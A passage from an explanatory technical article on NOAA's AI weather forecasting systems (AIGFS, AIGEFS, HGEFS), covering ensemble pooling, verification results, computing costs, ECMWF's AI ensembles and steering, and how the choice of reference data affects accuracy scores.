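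The larger number of members contributes very little. If GEFS were a perfect ensemble, doubling it from 31 to 62 members would lower the RMSE of its mean by 0.8% and its CRPS by 1.6%. Any larger gain has to come from the differences between the two systems.

Pooling also changes the spread:

pooled variance = average variance of the two ensembles + (difference of their means)² / 4

If two ensembles each have a spread of 2 °C and their means are 11 and 15 °C, the pooled ensemble has a variance of 4 + 16/4 = 8, or a spread of 2.8 °C. The extra spread is useful if the ensembles disagree because the weather is hard to predict, and it partly makes up for members that stay too close together. If the ensembles disagree because one is always too warm, the pooled ensemble is wider than it should be.

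NOAA's *Hybrid GFS Ensemble Products* (2025) lists only the mean and spread of the 62 members in the HGEFS files, so forecasters can't see how the individual forecasts are distributed. A mean of 10 millimeters of rain with a spread of 10 could come from members scattered across a continuous range or from two groups, one dry and one very wet. Users need the members of the two original ensembles to tell these cases apart or to calculate the chance of more than 25 millimeters.

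### NOAA's tests of the design

NOAA described the design in NCEP Office Note 522, *Development of a hybrid ML and physical model global ensemble system* (2025), by Jun Wang and seven colleagues, who tested several ways of building an AI ensemble and also tested combining one with GEFS. MLGEFS is based on their "Mixed" approach, which varies both the initial conditions and the model weights.

In an October 2025 summary, Wang and colleagues rated AIGEFS and GEFS as comparable and found that HGEFS did better than both for all major atmospheric fields, including 2-meter temperature, 10-meter wind and conditions higher up. HGEFS had the best CRPSS, spread-error ratio, and ensemble-mean RMSE and anomaly correlation. The summary doesn't include the size of any of these gains. In its launch release, NOAA made the slightly weaker claim that HGEFS was better on "most major verification metrics".

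The result is plausible because pooling helps most when two ensembles are similarly accurate but make different kinds of errors. Wang and colleagues also report one exception, in which HGEFS forecast hurricane intensity less well than GEFS alone. Half of the HGEFS members come from a network that underestimates hurricane intensity, and equal weighting carries part of that error into the combined forecast.

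### Two forecasts over the United States

The MLGEFS study examines the AI ensemble's behavior more closely, but it covers only two 16-day forecasts, a winter one from 27 February 2024 and a summer one from 1 July 2024. It compares MLGEFS with GEFS by scoring both against GDAS over the contiguous United States, mostly on 2-meter temperature and 500-hectopascal height. Both dates fall after the period NOAA used for training.

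The errors of the two ensemble means rose and fell together, and neither system was consistently better. The researchers see this similarity as a sign that GraphCast has learned some of the physics in its training data, but acknowledge that the shared starting states may partly explain it.

MLGEFS had less spread than GEFS early in the forecast, caught up around day 10 and had more after two weeks. Both ensembles were overconfident before about day 10. The spread in MLGEFS followed a sensible pattern, with more in low-pressure troughs and less in areas of high pressure. Maps of the two ensembles' spread at the 850-hectopascal level correlated at about 0.8.

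The MLGEFS forecasts were smoother than those of GEFS on every day of both cases. Averaging also improved them less. After the first two or three days, the GEFS mean was consistently more accurate than the GEFS control forecast. On many days, the MLGEFS mean was only as accurate as its control or less accurate.

To explain this, the researchers measured how far the control lies from the ensemble mean, relative to the spread. In GEFS this distance mostly grew with lead time, while in MLGEFS it stayed nearly constant. A simpler explanation is that each member is already blurred and has lost many of the unpredictable details that averaging would remove. The control may also have had better weights than some of the 30 saved sets.

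Some sets of model weights may simply be better than others, which could also explain why a few MLGEFS members were closest to the truth far more often than the rest. In a well-built ensemble, every member should be closest about equally often. Post-processing could correct each member separately or count the better ones more heavily, but two forecasts are far too few to tell which those are.

The study's least favorable conclusion was that GEFS already contained most of the information that MLGEFS could offer. At every grid point, the researchers identified the members of each ensemble with the smallest and largest errors. The best MLGEFS members were usually no closer to the truth than the best GEFS members, and the worst were usually no further away.

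This test depends heavily on spread. Suppose one ensemble forecasts 9, 11 and 13 °C, another forecasts 5, 11 and 17 °C, and the actual temperature is 16 °C. The two means are identical, but the wider ensemble's best member is closer (an error of 1 degree against 3) and its worst member is further off (11 against 7). MLGEFS had less spread than GEFS for most of the forecast, so it would show the narrower ensemble's pattern whatever information it held. The researchers name the small spread as a possible reason. The test also doesn't measure the correlation between the errors of the two means, which largely determines whether pooling helps, so it doesn't contradict NOAA's results for HGEFS.

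### An outside test on wind power

A forecasting company tested how well the ensembles predict sudden rises and falls in the output of 140 wind farms in Minnesota and Iowa (Collier, 2026, *Using Ensemble AI Models to Better Predict Ramping Events*). Grid operators call these changes ramps and pay heavily for missing them. The test ran from 1 October to 19 November 2025 and covered about 100 ramps in which output changed by at least 15% of capacity within six hours.

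GEFS had the smallest average error during ramps, about 15% at two days, while HGEFS had the largest, about 19%. Collier also blended each ensemble into an existing forecast made from 12 single models. Adding GEFS reduced the error by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and adding AIGEFS raised it by 2.3. Adding PMLGEFS, an experimental GraphCast ensemble that NOAA does not run operationally, reduced it by 2.8.

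The HGEFS result is odd because simply pooling two ensembles can't make the combined ensemble do worse than both of them. The error of the pooled mean is the average of the two ensemble means' errors, so its typical size can't exceed the average of their typical sizes. The same limit applies to the CRPS. Collier corrected each system's bias and variance separately before scoring it, and that step or another part of the processing may have put HGEFS at a disadvantage.

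The presentation also contains conflicting CRPS results. One slide shows PMLGEFS with the best score at most lead times and HGEFS in the middle, while the summary slide shows GEFS with the best score at all lead times and HGEFS with the worst. The comparison of AIGEFS with GEFS doesn't depend on pooling and deserves more weight, but it covers only one region in one autumn.

HGEFS's one advantage was that its 62 members bracketed the actual output in 92% to 97% of ramps, compared with 85% to 89% for GEFS. A grid operator who wants to know the worst plausible case might value that more than an accurate mean.

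### The claim of 18 to 24 extra hours

NOAA's statements about AIGEFS are hard to reconcile with one another or with these tests:

| Source | AI ensemble compared with GEFS | Measure behind the comparison | Period | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLGEFS study, September 2025 | Similar error, little added information | RMSE, spread, best and worst members | Two forecasts from 2024 | MLGEFS |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2025 | Comparable | Not stated for AIGEFS | Not stated | AIGEFS |
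| Launch release, December 2025 | 18 to 24 hours more skill, but also comparable | Not stated | "Early results" | AIGEFS |
| NOAA's verification page | An additional day of skill | Not stated | Not stated | AIGEFS |
| Collier, June 2026 | Less accurate for wind-power ramps | Average error, blending | 50 days in late 2025 | AIGEFS |

The two statements in the release, which insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reprints, could both be true if they refer to different things. An ensemble might extend useful forecasts of the large-scale pattern at 500 hectopascals by a day without improving forecasts of temperature or wind near the ground. A developer could then fairly call its overall performance comparable. But neither the release nor NOAA's verification page gives the variable, region or lead time for the gain.

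A gain of this size would be less surprising for a single forecast. In Canada's tests, the physics-based model's error in 500-hectopascal height grew by about 10 meters a day between days five and ten. The fine-tuned GraphCast's error was 8 meters smaller on day ten, equivalent to a gain of roughly 19 hours in forecast lead time. Part of such an advantage comes from the smoothness of AI forecasts, but averaging 31 members makes the GEFS mean smooth too. An AI ensemble should therefore have a smaller lead over GEFS than a single AI forecast has over the GFS. The weak effect of averaging in MLGEFS also suggests this.

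Changes between versions could explain some of the conflict. Collier reports that PMLGEFS was trained to minimize error at each grid point, while AIGEFS was trained to minimize "spectral harmonic error", a loss calculated from waves on the globe. If so, the launched ensemble differed from the one in the two-case study and could have been more accurate. NOAA's change log lists such a loss only for AIGFS 1.0, in an entry that the July 2026 service notice contradicts, so it is unclear whether AIGEFS was trained with one. In Collier's test, AIGEFS did worse than PMLGEFS at most tasks.

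"Comparable" is the safer description of AIGEFS. It appears in both the developers' summary and the release, and the results of the two-case study are consistent with it. The 18-to-24-hour figure may be correct for some measure, but forecasters can't rely on it unless NOAA says which one. The case for HGEFS is stronger because NOAA at least names the fields and scores on which it performed better.

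### Networks trained to produce a range

AIGEFS makes an ensemble from a network that DeepMind designed to produce a single forecast. Newer systems are trained from the start to produce a range of outcomes. ECMWF put one of these, AIFS ENS, into operation in the summer of 2025, about half a year before AIGEFS.

AIFS ENS takes random noise as input along with weather data. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that the network learns to turn this noise into realistic differences between forecasts. During training, it produces four forecasts for the same time, and a loss function based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates them together.

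Training on the CRPS removes the advantage of blurred forecasts. Suppose a grid cell will get either 10 millimeters of rain or none, with equal odds. The expected squared error is lowest for a forecast of 5 millimeters, which is certain to be wrong. Under the CRPS, where lower is better, two members that both forecast 5 millimeters score 5, while one member at 0 and one at 10 score 2.5. The network therefore scores better when each member is a plausible outcome and the members differ. The CRPS also directly rewards the right amount of spread, which the training of AIGEFS does not.

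According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, every AIFS ENS member, including the control, is a random draw. ECMWF lists only the unaltered control analysis as the starting state for version 2, so all the spread apparently comes from the random noise. That would be the reverse of NOAA's first attempt, which varied the starting states and kept the network fixed.

In ECMWF's evaluation, AIFS ENS outperformed the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%. It had higher skill for upper-air variables but did worse higher in the atmosphere, such as for temperature at 100 hectopascals. Training with a probabilistic loss does not guarantee the right spread either. In 207 forecasts between October 2025 and May 2026, Polichtchouk and colleagues found that AIFS ENS had far too much spread at short lead times, whereas MLGEFS has too little. Beyond about day 10, the spread of AIFS ENS matched its error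 more closely than the physics-based ensemble's did.

Google DeepMind's GenCast reaches a similar goal with a different method, diffusion. It starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a plausible state of the atmosphere, guided by the preceding weather. Each new sample of noise leads to a different forecast. The refinement takes several passes through the network for every time step, so GenCast is slower than some other AI models. The MLGEFS team plans to test a diffusion model to see whether it gives more spread and sharper maps.

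These systems are improving quickly. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that Google's newest model beat AIFS ENS by an average of about 10% on upper-level variables in the first week of the forecast, in a live comparison from 1 July to 11 August 2026. That is a short test, but NOAA's ensemble is built on a network from 2022, and ensembles trained on a probabilistic score have since become the usual standard of comparison.

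### Steering a physics-based ensemble

HGEFS combines the two kinds of forecast only after both have finished. ECMWF has tested a closer combination, in which an AI ensemble steers the physics-based one while it runs. At every time step, the model adds a small correction to its equations:

correction = −(X_physics − X_AI) / τ

X is temperature (adjusted for moisture) or vorticity, a measure of how strongly the air rotates. The constant τ is 12 hours. If the physics-based forecast differed from the AI forecast by 10 units and nothing else affected the gap, it would shrink to about 3.7 units in 12 hours. Polichtchouk and colleagues phase the correction in over the first half day. They apply it only in the troposphere, because AI models have no consistent advantage higher up, and only to features longer than about 2,000 kilometers. Smaller features develop under the physical equations, on a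 9-kilometer grid.

Each of the 50 physics-based members follows its own AI member, and the two start from the same altered initial state. If all 50 followed one AI forecast, their large-scale patterns would converge and the ensemble's spread would collapse.

In the 207 test forecasts, steering extended useful skill by up to two days in the tropics and by about half a day elsewhere, compared with the same physics-based ensemble unsteered. Upper-air scores in the tropics improved by up to 25%, while scores near the ground typically improved by 1% to 3% when measured against weather-station readings. The steered ensemble was about as good as AIFS ENS for large-scale conditions aloft and clearly better for 10-meter wind, probably because of its finer grid. AIFS ENS was substantially better for 2-meter temperature.

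Steering gives forecasters members that combine the AI model's large-scale pattern with the physics-based model's detail. In HGEFS, which uses pooling, half the members are smooth and half are detailed, and the mean blurs both. But pooling is much easier to run, because it needs no change to the physics-based model and the two ensembles can run at the same time. With steering, the physics-based runs can't start until the AI forecast is ready, and in ECMWF's test they took about 9% more computing.

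NOAA could not assume that steering GEFS with AIGEFS would give the same result. The steered members adopt the AI ensemble's large-scale spread, so if that spread is too small, the physics-based ensemble becomes overconfident too. For this reason, Polichtchouk and colleagues rejected using a network trained on squared error and run from altered starting conditions. AIGEFS has more spread than that approach gives because it uses 30 sets of weights, but its test version still had less spread than GEFS for the first ten days. Canada avoided the problem by using GraphCast to steer a single forecast, which extended its skill by up to 34 hours.

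## Computing cost, and what the AI models still need from physics-based systems

NOAA could run a second 31-member ensemble because an AI forecast takes very little computing once the network is trained. A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs and finishes in about 40 minutes. Wang and colleagues describe this as four times faster than the GFS, which implies that a GFS forecast takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes. AIGEFS uses about 9% of the computing that GEFS needs.

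These figures cover only the forecast itself. They exclude the network's training, as well as the observations, data assimilation and short physics-based forecasts that produce its starting states.

### Where the saving comes from

AIGFS needs less computing than the GFS mainly because it takes fewer steps on a coarser grid. In a 16-day forecast, the GFS updates about 400 million cells more than 10,000 times, for a total of over 4 trillion cell updates, each involving several variables. AIGFS calculates 86 million values 64 times, for a total of about 5.5 billion values.

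However, each of those values takes a lot of arithmetic. A small network in GraphCast's processor computes each message by turning three lists of 512 numbers into one, which takes about a million multiplications. The processor computes one message for each of 327,660 edges in each of 16 layers, so a six-hour step takes about 5.5 trillion multiplications, or roughly 64,000 per forecast value. A physics-based model probably needs far fewer per value per step, so GraphCast reduces the arithmetic by much less than the number of steps suggests.

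GraphCast suits modern hardware because nearly all of its arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do extremely fast, and because the network still works when numbers are rounded to a few digits. A physics-based model spends much of its time moving data, because each grid cell needs its neighbors' latest values before every short time step.

### Four minutes or 40

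In NOAA's tests, GraphCast ran much faster than AIGFS does in daily service. Tabas and colleagues report that GraphCast produced a 16-day forecast in less than four minutes on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, and a ten-day forecast in two minutes.

NOAA hasn't said what hardware the operational runs use. Its operational supercomputers have CPUs but no GPUs, so AIGFS probably runs on CPUs, which would explain most of the tenfold difference. Preparing the input and writing the output may account for some of the rest.

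The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many processors AIGFS needs compared with GFS. Computing resources are roughly the number of processors multiplied by the time they run. If AIGFS uses 0.3% of the resources in a quarter of the time, it occupies about 1.2% as many processors, or one for every 83 that GFS uses.

For forecasters, the gain in speed is modest. Neither AIGFS nor the GFS can start until the analysis is ready. After that, AIGFS delivers its day-16 map about two hours earlier than the GFS. But the GFS releases its output as it runs, and at a steady pace it would reach day three after half an hour. AIGFS would take seven or eight minutes at best, so a forecaster concerned with the next three days gains little more than 20 minutes. HGEFS gains no time over GEFS, because it needs the output of both ensembles.

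### The effect of resolution

NOAA's 0.3% figure compares forecasts with different levels of detail, since AIGFS uses 28-kilometer cells and GFS uses 13-kilometer cells. A physics-based forecast needs about eight times as much computing when the cell width is halved, so GFS would need only about a tenth of its present computing with 28-kilometer cells. AIGFS would use 3% of that, a saving of 97% rather than 99.7%.

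The comparison between the ensembles is more even because both have quarter-degree grids. Wang and colleagues report that AIGEFS uses 9% of the resources of "the same resolution operational GEFS", and the launch release, reprinted by WeatherNation, also compares AIGEFS with GEFS.

The 9% figure is still puzzling. If one AI forecast uses 0.3% as much computing as a GFS forecast, 31 of them use 9.3% as much, which is suspiciously close to 9%. Both comparisons can be correct only if all of GEFS uses about as much computing as one GFS forecast. Scaling by grid width and number of layers suggests that GEFS uses roughly twice that, in which case AIGEFS would use about 4% of GEFS's computing. The developers may have divided by GFS's computing instead of GEFS's, or the scaling rule may be too crude. In either case, AIGEFS uses less than a tenth as much computing as GEFS.

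HGEFS needs both the AI ensemble and the physics-based GEFS, so it uses about 9% more computing than GEFS alone. NOAA's promise of better forecasts for a fraction of the computing doesn't apply to HGEFS, the ensemble that scored best in its tests. HGEFS still takes much less computing than getting 62 members by adding 31 physics-based forecasts to GEFS, which would double the computing.

NOAA still runs the older systems, so its total use of computing has gone up slightly. That the AI models need little computing matters more for what NOAA could add than for reducing this total. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) describes speed as the most salient feature of AI models because it allows very large ensembles.

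By NOAA's figures, one run of GEFS uses as much computing as about 340 AI members. An event with a 1% chance would appear in three or four of those members on average, while a 31-member ensemble would miss it 73% of the time. This assumes that the members vary as much as the real weather could. AIGEFS gets its variety from 30 sets of weights, so NOAA would need more sets, or a network designed to produce a range of outcomes, before a tenfold larger ensemble was worth running.

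### What training adds

Daryl Kleist of the Environmental Modeling Center told CBS News that NOAA's percentages ignore the cost of training. NOAA's four weeks on up to 32 NVIDIA H100 processors come to at most 21,500 processor-hours. The table compares this with other training runs and with a year of forecasts, at four runs a day and four minutes per forecast on an A100:

| Work | Processor-hours | Processor |
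|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's original training | About 21,500 | Google AI chip |
| NOAA's further training, two networks | At most 21,500 | NVIDIA H100 |
| Canada's further training, one network | About 890 | NVIDIA A100 |
| One year of AIGFS | About 100 | NVIDIA A100 |
| One year of AIGEFS | About 3,000 | NVIDIA A100 |

NOAA's further training took up to seven times as many processor-hours as running both AI systems for a year would on A100s. The ratio in actual computation is probably higher, because an H100 is considerably faster than an A100.

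Training looks like a smaller computing load when compared with running the GFS. In the 21,500 hours of A100 time that training took, the same chip could make about 320,000 AIGFS forecasts. If each uses 0.3% of the computing of a GFS forecast, together they would use as much as 970 GFS forecasts, or eight months of the GFS at four runs a day. This conversion is rough because the 0.3% may refer to different hardware. But it suggests that if AIGFS had replaced the GFS forecast, within about a year NOAA would have saved as much computing as training used. For Subich's Canadian experiment, which used much less computing, the same calculation gives ten days.

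DeepMind's training of GraphCast adds about as much computing again, though everyone who uses the model shares the benefit. NOAA will also have to repeat its fine-tuning from time to time. The National Weather Service reports new fine-tuning for the July 2026 upgrade, and a major new version of the GFS would probably require another round because it would change the analyses that AIGFS starts from.

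### What every forecast starts from

AIGFS needs GDAS analyses to run, and AIGEFS needs the starting states it shares with GEFS. The analysis requires a physics-based forecast of only a few hours, and neither model uses the other 15 days of the GFS forecast. NOAA could in principle stop the long GFS forecasts, keep GDAS running and still start AIGFS four times a day, but it would lose the finer grid and hourly output of the GFS. If it also stopped the long GEFS forecasts, it would lose HGEFS. It would also lose the outlook beyond day 16, because GEFS runs for up to 35 days, according to *Understanding Similarities and Differences*.

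Data assimilation itself takes a lot of computing, partly because it uses ensembles to estimate how uncertain the short forecast is at each place. AI may reduce the computing needed. *Data driven emulation of background error variance in variational data assimilation*, an ECMWF study, describes a machine-learning method that reproduces the uncertainty estimates of a 50-member ensemble from only five members. The resulting forecasts were about as good as those from the full operational system.

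A better analysis should also improve AI forecasts, but researchers have found it hard to measure by how much. In earlier work, Vonich and Hakim used hindsight to search for the starting state that would have given GraphCast the best ten-day forecast. Small changes to the ERA5 analysis reduced the error by an average of 86% over 732 starting times. Many of these changes evidently compensated for flaws in GraphCast itself. When Huawei's Pangu-Weather started from the same altered states, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, whereas changes that only corrected errors in ERA5 should have helped it almost as much as GraphCast.

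Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model, using a one-degree version of GraphCast. They first kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the network's weights for each forecast, which improved the forecasts by an amount similar to adjusting the starting state. A good fit to the later weather therefore can't show whether the starting state or the network caused the error.

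They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather alike. With this rule, the gap between the two models' average error reductions shrank from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast improved about as much as before. Changes that help two different networks are more likely to be real corrections to the analysis. The method could help centers find recurring errors in their analyses, but it can't be used for live forecasts because it requires data on the following ten days' weather.

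### Fewer balloons and fewer staff

The National Weather Service suspended or reduced balloon launches at several stations in early 2025 because it was short of staff. NOAA doesn't appear to have published a test of how this affected its AI forecasts, but how the systems work gives some indication.

Any loss of observations affects both AIGFS and the GFS through the analysis. Doubling the error of the analysis everywhere would shorten the useful forecast by about two days. Losing a few balloon stations would have a much smaller effect, because satellites, aircraft and the remaining balloons cover much of the gap. Balloons are still more important than other observations in proportion to their number, because centers also use them to check and correct satellite measurements.

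AI models could react differently from the GFS. Vonich and Hakim note that these models strongly suppress small-scale noise in a starting state, so a local error might fade within a step or two, though an error across a large region would not. AIGFS also learned from analyses that used the observing network of recent years. If a lasting change in that network systematically shifted the analyses, AIGFS might treat the shift as real weather until NOAA retrained it. The effect would probably be much smaller than the initial shock of switching to another center's analyses.

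The Science Advisory Board reports that recent federal budget cuts have depleted modeling expertise at NOAA and throughout the US research and operations community. It also considers federal agencies slower than US industry to adopt AI models. A trained network needs little day-to-day attention, but NOAA still needs specialists to maintain GDAS, investigate bad forecasts and retrain the network when the analyses change. AI models save computing time, but their developers are often the same people who maintain the physics-based systems.

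### Forecasting directly from observations

ECMWF is testing AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), a system that learns only from observations. It uses no reanalysis for training and no physics-based analysis to start its forecasts. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the first real-time version.

The observations arrive as scattered readings of different kinds, so the system first arranges them on a grid. It then goes through the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, building an internal picture of the atmosphere, and continues from there to forecast what the instruments will measure. Over those 30 hours, the network does part of data assimilation, because it must carry information from one window to the next and fill the gaps between readings. A conventional analysis also retains information from much older observations, which each short forecast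 passes on to the next.

ECMWF spent about a year connecting the AI-DOP prototype to its live observation feed. The feed updates every ten minutes, and a forecast can be ready within minutes of the latest observations. In principle, AI-DOP could issue a new forecast every hour or half hour, while AIGFS has to wait for an analysis that is produced every six hours. ECMWF runs two versions of AI-DOP daily, with grid spacings of about 100 and 30 kilometers.

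So far, AI-DOP uses only part of the available data. It takes readings from weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft, and several types of satellite measurement. ECMWF plans to add microwave imagers soon. The historical data in earlier experiments were complete and carefully prepared, but live data arrive late, contain errors and sometimes stop altogether. ECMWF lists quality control and changes in the global observing system among the main difficulties.

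ECMWF presents the prototype as evidence that such forecasts can capture significant weather events. A few successful cases can't establish the prototype's average accuracy, and ECMWF continues to run its conventional data assimilation. If the method succeeds, a weather center could save the computing needed to make an analysis, but it would depend on balloons and satellites at least as much as before. It would also have no physics-based forecast to fill the gaps where observations are missing.

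### NOAA's plans for both kinds of model

NOAA says the AI models supplement its traditional ones, and its plans are consistent with that. *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out how NOAA intends to use AI throughout its forecasting system, but gives no timetable or budget for individual projects. The office was formed by merging the Environmental Modeling Center with another NOAA laboratory.

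Some of NOAA's plans would extend AI forecasting to hurricanes, air quality, the ocean, sea ice and waves. The agency also intends to train models on observations, somewhat like AI-DOP, both for specific sites and on a regular grid. Other plans would put AI inside the physics-based models, where neural networks could replace some of the slow approximate formulas for processes smaller than a grid cell.

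NOAA's plans for data assimilation could change how much AIGFS depends on physics. The agency wants AI to help select and correct observations, estimate the errors of short forecasts and, possibly, make those forecasts itself. If it did, GDAS would correct an AI forecast instead of a physics-based one. This would be faster, but it could also carry the AI model's faults into the analysis. Where observations are sparse or unreliable, the correction is small. If it removes only 20% of the difference between forecast and observation, most of any blurring or bias in the short forecast remains. Future networks trained on those analyses could learn the same faults. Du and colleagues don't discuss this risk, and NOAA would have to test for it.

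NOAA's most ambitious goal is a global system with a 3-kilometer grid and a new analysis every hour, which Du and colleagues call a "modeling moonshot". They don't say how much of the system would be physics-based, but they discuss it together with plans to modernize NOAA's old forecasting software. By the same scaling rule as before, a physics-based forecast at 3 kilometers would need about 80 times as much computing as the GFS, so stopping the GFS entirely would free only a little over 1% of the computing needed.

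NOAA is still introducing new physics-based models. The Rapid Refresh Forecast System, which began operating in November 2026, replaces several aging regional systems. In CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026), Weather Service director Ken Graham calls the new system the biggest improvement to the agency's regional models in years.

All these models will soon run on different computers. In 2026, NOAA announced that it would move its operational supercomputing to the commercial cloud, with Google Cloud as the main provider. It plans to transfer its operations, including the GFS and GEFS, through early 2027 and to finish by December 2027. NOAA expects fewer and shorter outages, quicker updates, and extra computing power when it needs it, such as during hurricane season. It did not give a price in the announcement.

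The move would also give NOAA access to the latest chips. If AIGFS ran on GPUs there, it could take about four minutes instead of 40, as it did in developers' tests. NOAA expects the next generation of AI tools, which it is developing with Google, to produce a global forecast in seconds. That would save forecasters at most another 40 minutes, because they would still wait for the observations and the analysis.

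Google developed the neural network behind NOAA's AI models, and the contract also makes it the main supplier of NOAA's operational computing. NOAA has its own trained version of GraphCast, so it could run AIGFS elsewhere, but moving all its forecast models again would be a major undertaking. *NOAA wants better forecasts* (Robles, 2026) reports that NOAA was still working out how to make the transition in late October 2026.

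## Everyday accuracy since the launch

NOAA's AI models went live in December 2025, but outside users had no public record of their accuracy for six months. Shi and colleagues report that NOAA added AIGFS to its Evaluation and Verification System on 16 June 2026. The National Weather Service made the results public the next day. During the models' first winter, forecasters outside the agency had little to judge them by except NOAA's launch claims, the developers' earlier tests and their own experience.

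### How NOAA scores the forecasts

Once the forecast time has passed, NOAA's software compares each forecast with analyses and with reports from weather stations and balloons. To compare a forecast with a report, it estimates the forecast value at the instrument's location from the surrounding grid points.

For a larger study, NOAA reran several models on the weather of 2025, with four ten-day forecasts a day, or 1,460 for each model, and scored them against station, balloon and other conventional observations. It sorts the errors by lead time, by region (the globe, each hemisphere and the contiguous United States) and by variable, including temperature, wind and humidity near the ground and at three levels higher up. The results appear as percentages:

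improvement = 100 × (RMSE of the old model − RMSE of the new model) / RMSE of the old model

If the GFS has a typical error of 2.0 °C and another model 1.8 °C, the improvement is 10%.

This study includes nested-EAGLE, an experimental AI model with a finer grid over the United States. AIGFS's global forecasts were better than nested-EAGLE's. NOAA attributes this to training data, since AIGFS was trained on 45 years of ERA5 plus GDAS analyses, and nested-EAGLE on eight years of NOAA's own model data.

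### Why analyses and observations give different scores

An AI model learns the faults of the analyses it trains on. If GDAS is 1 °C too cold in a certain valley on clear nights, a network trained on it learns to forecast temperatures 1 °C too cold there. That error shows up when NOAA compares the forecasts with thermometer readings, but not when it scores them against GDAS.

Germany's weather service has seen a similar gap with its AI model, AICON, which it trained on its own reanalysis and put into operation in September 2025. *AICON* (2026) compares a year of the model's forecasts with those of the service's physics-based model. AICON's advantage was much larger when measured against the service's own analysis than against stations and balloons. Faults that AICON shares with the analysis may explain some of this difference, but the balloon comparison also adds error because the forecasts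 must be converted from the model's levels to the heights of the measurements.

A smaller gain against observations doesn't have to mean that the larger one was false. A thermometer measures one spot and a grid cell is an average over hundreds of square kilometers, so even a perfect forecast for the cell would miss the reading. If that mismatch is typically 1.5 °C and independent of the forecast error, the two combine like this:

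| | Error for the cell | Error against the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | 2.0 °C | √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.50 °C |
| AI model | 1.8 °C | √(1.8² + 1.5²) = 2.34 °C |
| Improvement | 10% | 6% |

The AI model is just as good in both columns, but the mismatch hides part of its advantage.

Scoring forecasts against an analysis sometimes favors the physics-based model. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, tested ECMWF's single-forecast AI model. One day ahead, it predicted some winds worse than ECMWF's physics-based model when scored against analyses, but not when scored against balloon observations. Lang and colleagues suspect that the physics-based forecast and the analysis still share errors at that range. AIGFS has the same disadvantage when scored against GDAS analyses, so its short-range scores against balloons deserve more attention than those against analyses.

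Smoother analyses and forecasts can lower the RMSE of tropical winds when each center scores its forecasts against its own analysis, according to *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025). Smoothness helps less when forecasts are scored against observations.

The choice of reference can change a model's score substantially. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), a test of how realistically models reproduce extreme weather, gives the GFS 26.8 points against ERA5 and 30.3 against NOAA's own analysis. The lowest-scoring AI model had 35.5 points against ERA5, so changing the GFS's reference closed about 40% of the gap between them. The two GFS scores don't cover exactly the same samples, but the AI models' lead clearly depends in part on whose data serve as the reference.

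### AIGFS against the GFS

Shi and colleagues found that AIGFS 1.0 had a higher ACC for geopotential height than the current GFS, version 16, and that the difference was statistically significant. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it could still be small, and their written conclusions don't include its size or the months it covers. The result agrees with the developers' tests on 2023. This comparison is also the one most likely to favor AIGFS, because height is a smooth, large-scale field and the ACC doesn't penalize a forecast for being too weak.

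The smaller bias reported in 2-meter temperature over the contiguous United States is welcome, since temperature near the ground was a weak point of the fine-tuned test version. But a model that is 3 °C too warm one day and 3 °C too cold the next has an average bias of zero, so a forecaster would also want to see the RMSE.

Rain is the clearest weakness. In slides from 2026 on its research flights into atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring much of the West Coast's rain, NOAA concludes that AIGFS "still can't perform well for precipitation forecasts". The slides compare AIGFS and the next version of the GFS with the current one, over the West and the whole contiguous United States. They use the equitable threat score (ETS), which measures how well a model forecasts that rain will exceed some threshold, such as 1 inch in 24 hours:

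ETS = (H − R) / (H + M + F − R), with R = (H + M) × (H + F) / N

H is the number of hits, M the number of misses and F the number of false alarms. R is the number of hits that guessing would give, and N is the total number of cases. A perfect forecast scores 1. Blurring hurts this score badly, as an invented example with 1,000 cases and 50 real heavy falls shows:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | ETS |
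|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp forecast | 25 | 25 | 15 | 0.37 |
| Blurred forecast | 12 | 38 | 3 | 0.22 |

The blurred model hardly ever forecasts an inch of rain, because it spreads the heaviest rain over too wide an area. When it does, it is right 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the sharp model.

NOAA's slides give three explanations: AIGFS works from patterns and may not have learned the physics of saturated air, heavy rain is rare in the training data, and the grid is too coarse. All three are plausible, but they apply about equally to ECMWF's AI models, which have a similar grid and also learned mainly from ERA5. Yet *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that ECMWF's AI precipitation forecasts are about 10% better than its physics-based ones in the medium range, a gain of half a day to a day of lead time.

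Part of the contradiction may come from the measures. ECMWF's figure is for precipitation in general, and a model can do well on ordinary rain while missing the inch-a-day storms that matter in California. Lead time also matters. Lang and colleagues found that outside the tropics, an early version of ECMWF's AI model was worse than the physics-based model at short range and better later on. GraphCast's original loss function may also contribute, because it gave precipitation less than 1.5% of the total weight. NOAA would have to vary that weight to test this explanation.

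The slides include scores for January to March 2026, when version 1.0 was running. The National Weather Service says version 1.1 improved precipitation forecasts, and the coming winter on the West Coast will be a good test of that claim.

### From an ACC curve to days of useful forecast

NOAA has long converted ACC scores into days. NOAA's *Global Model Verification (Medium-Range Weather)* has a chart of the GFS's "useful forecast day" that goes back to 1989. The scores below are invented, but the shape is typical, and the usual threshold of 0.6 falls between two of the whole days:

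| Lead time | Physics-based model | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 6 days | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 7 days | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 8 days | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 9 days | 0.54 | 0.58 |

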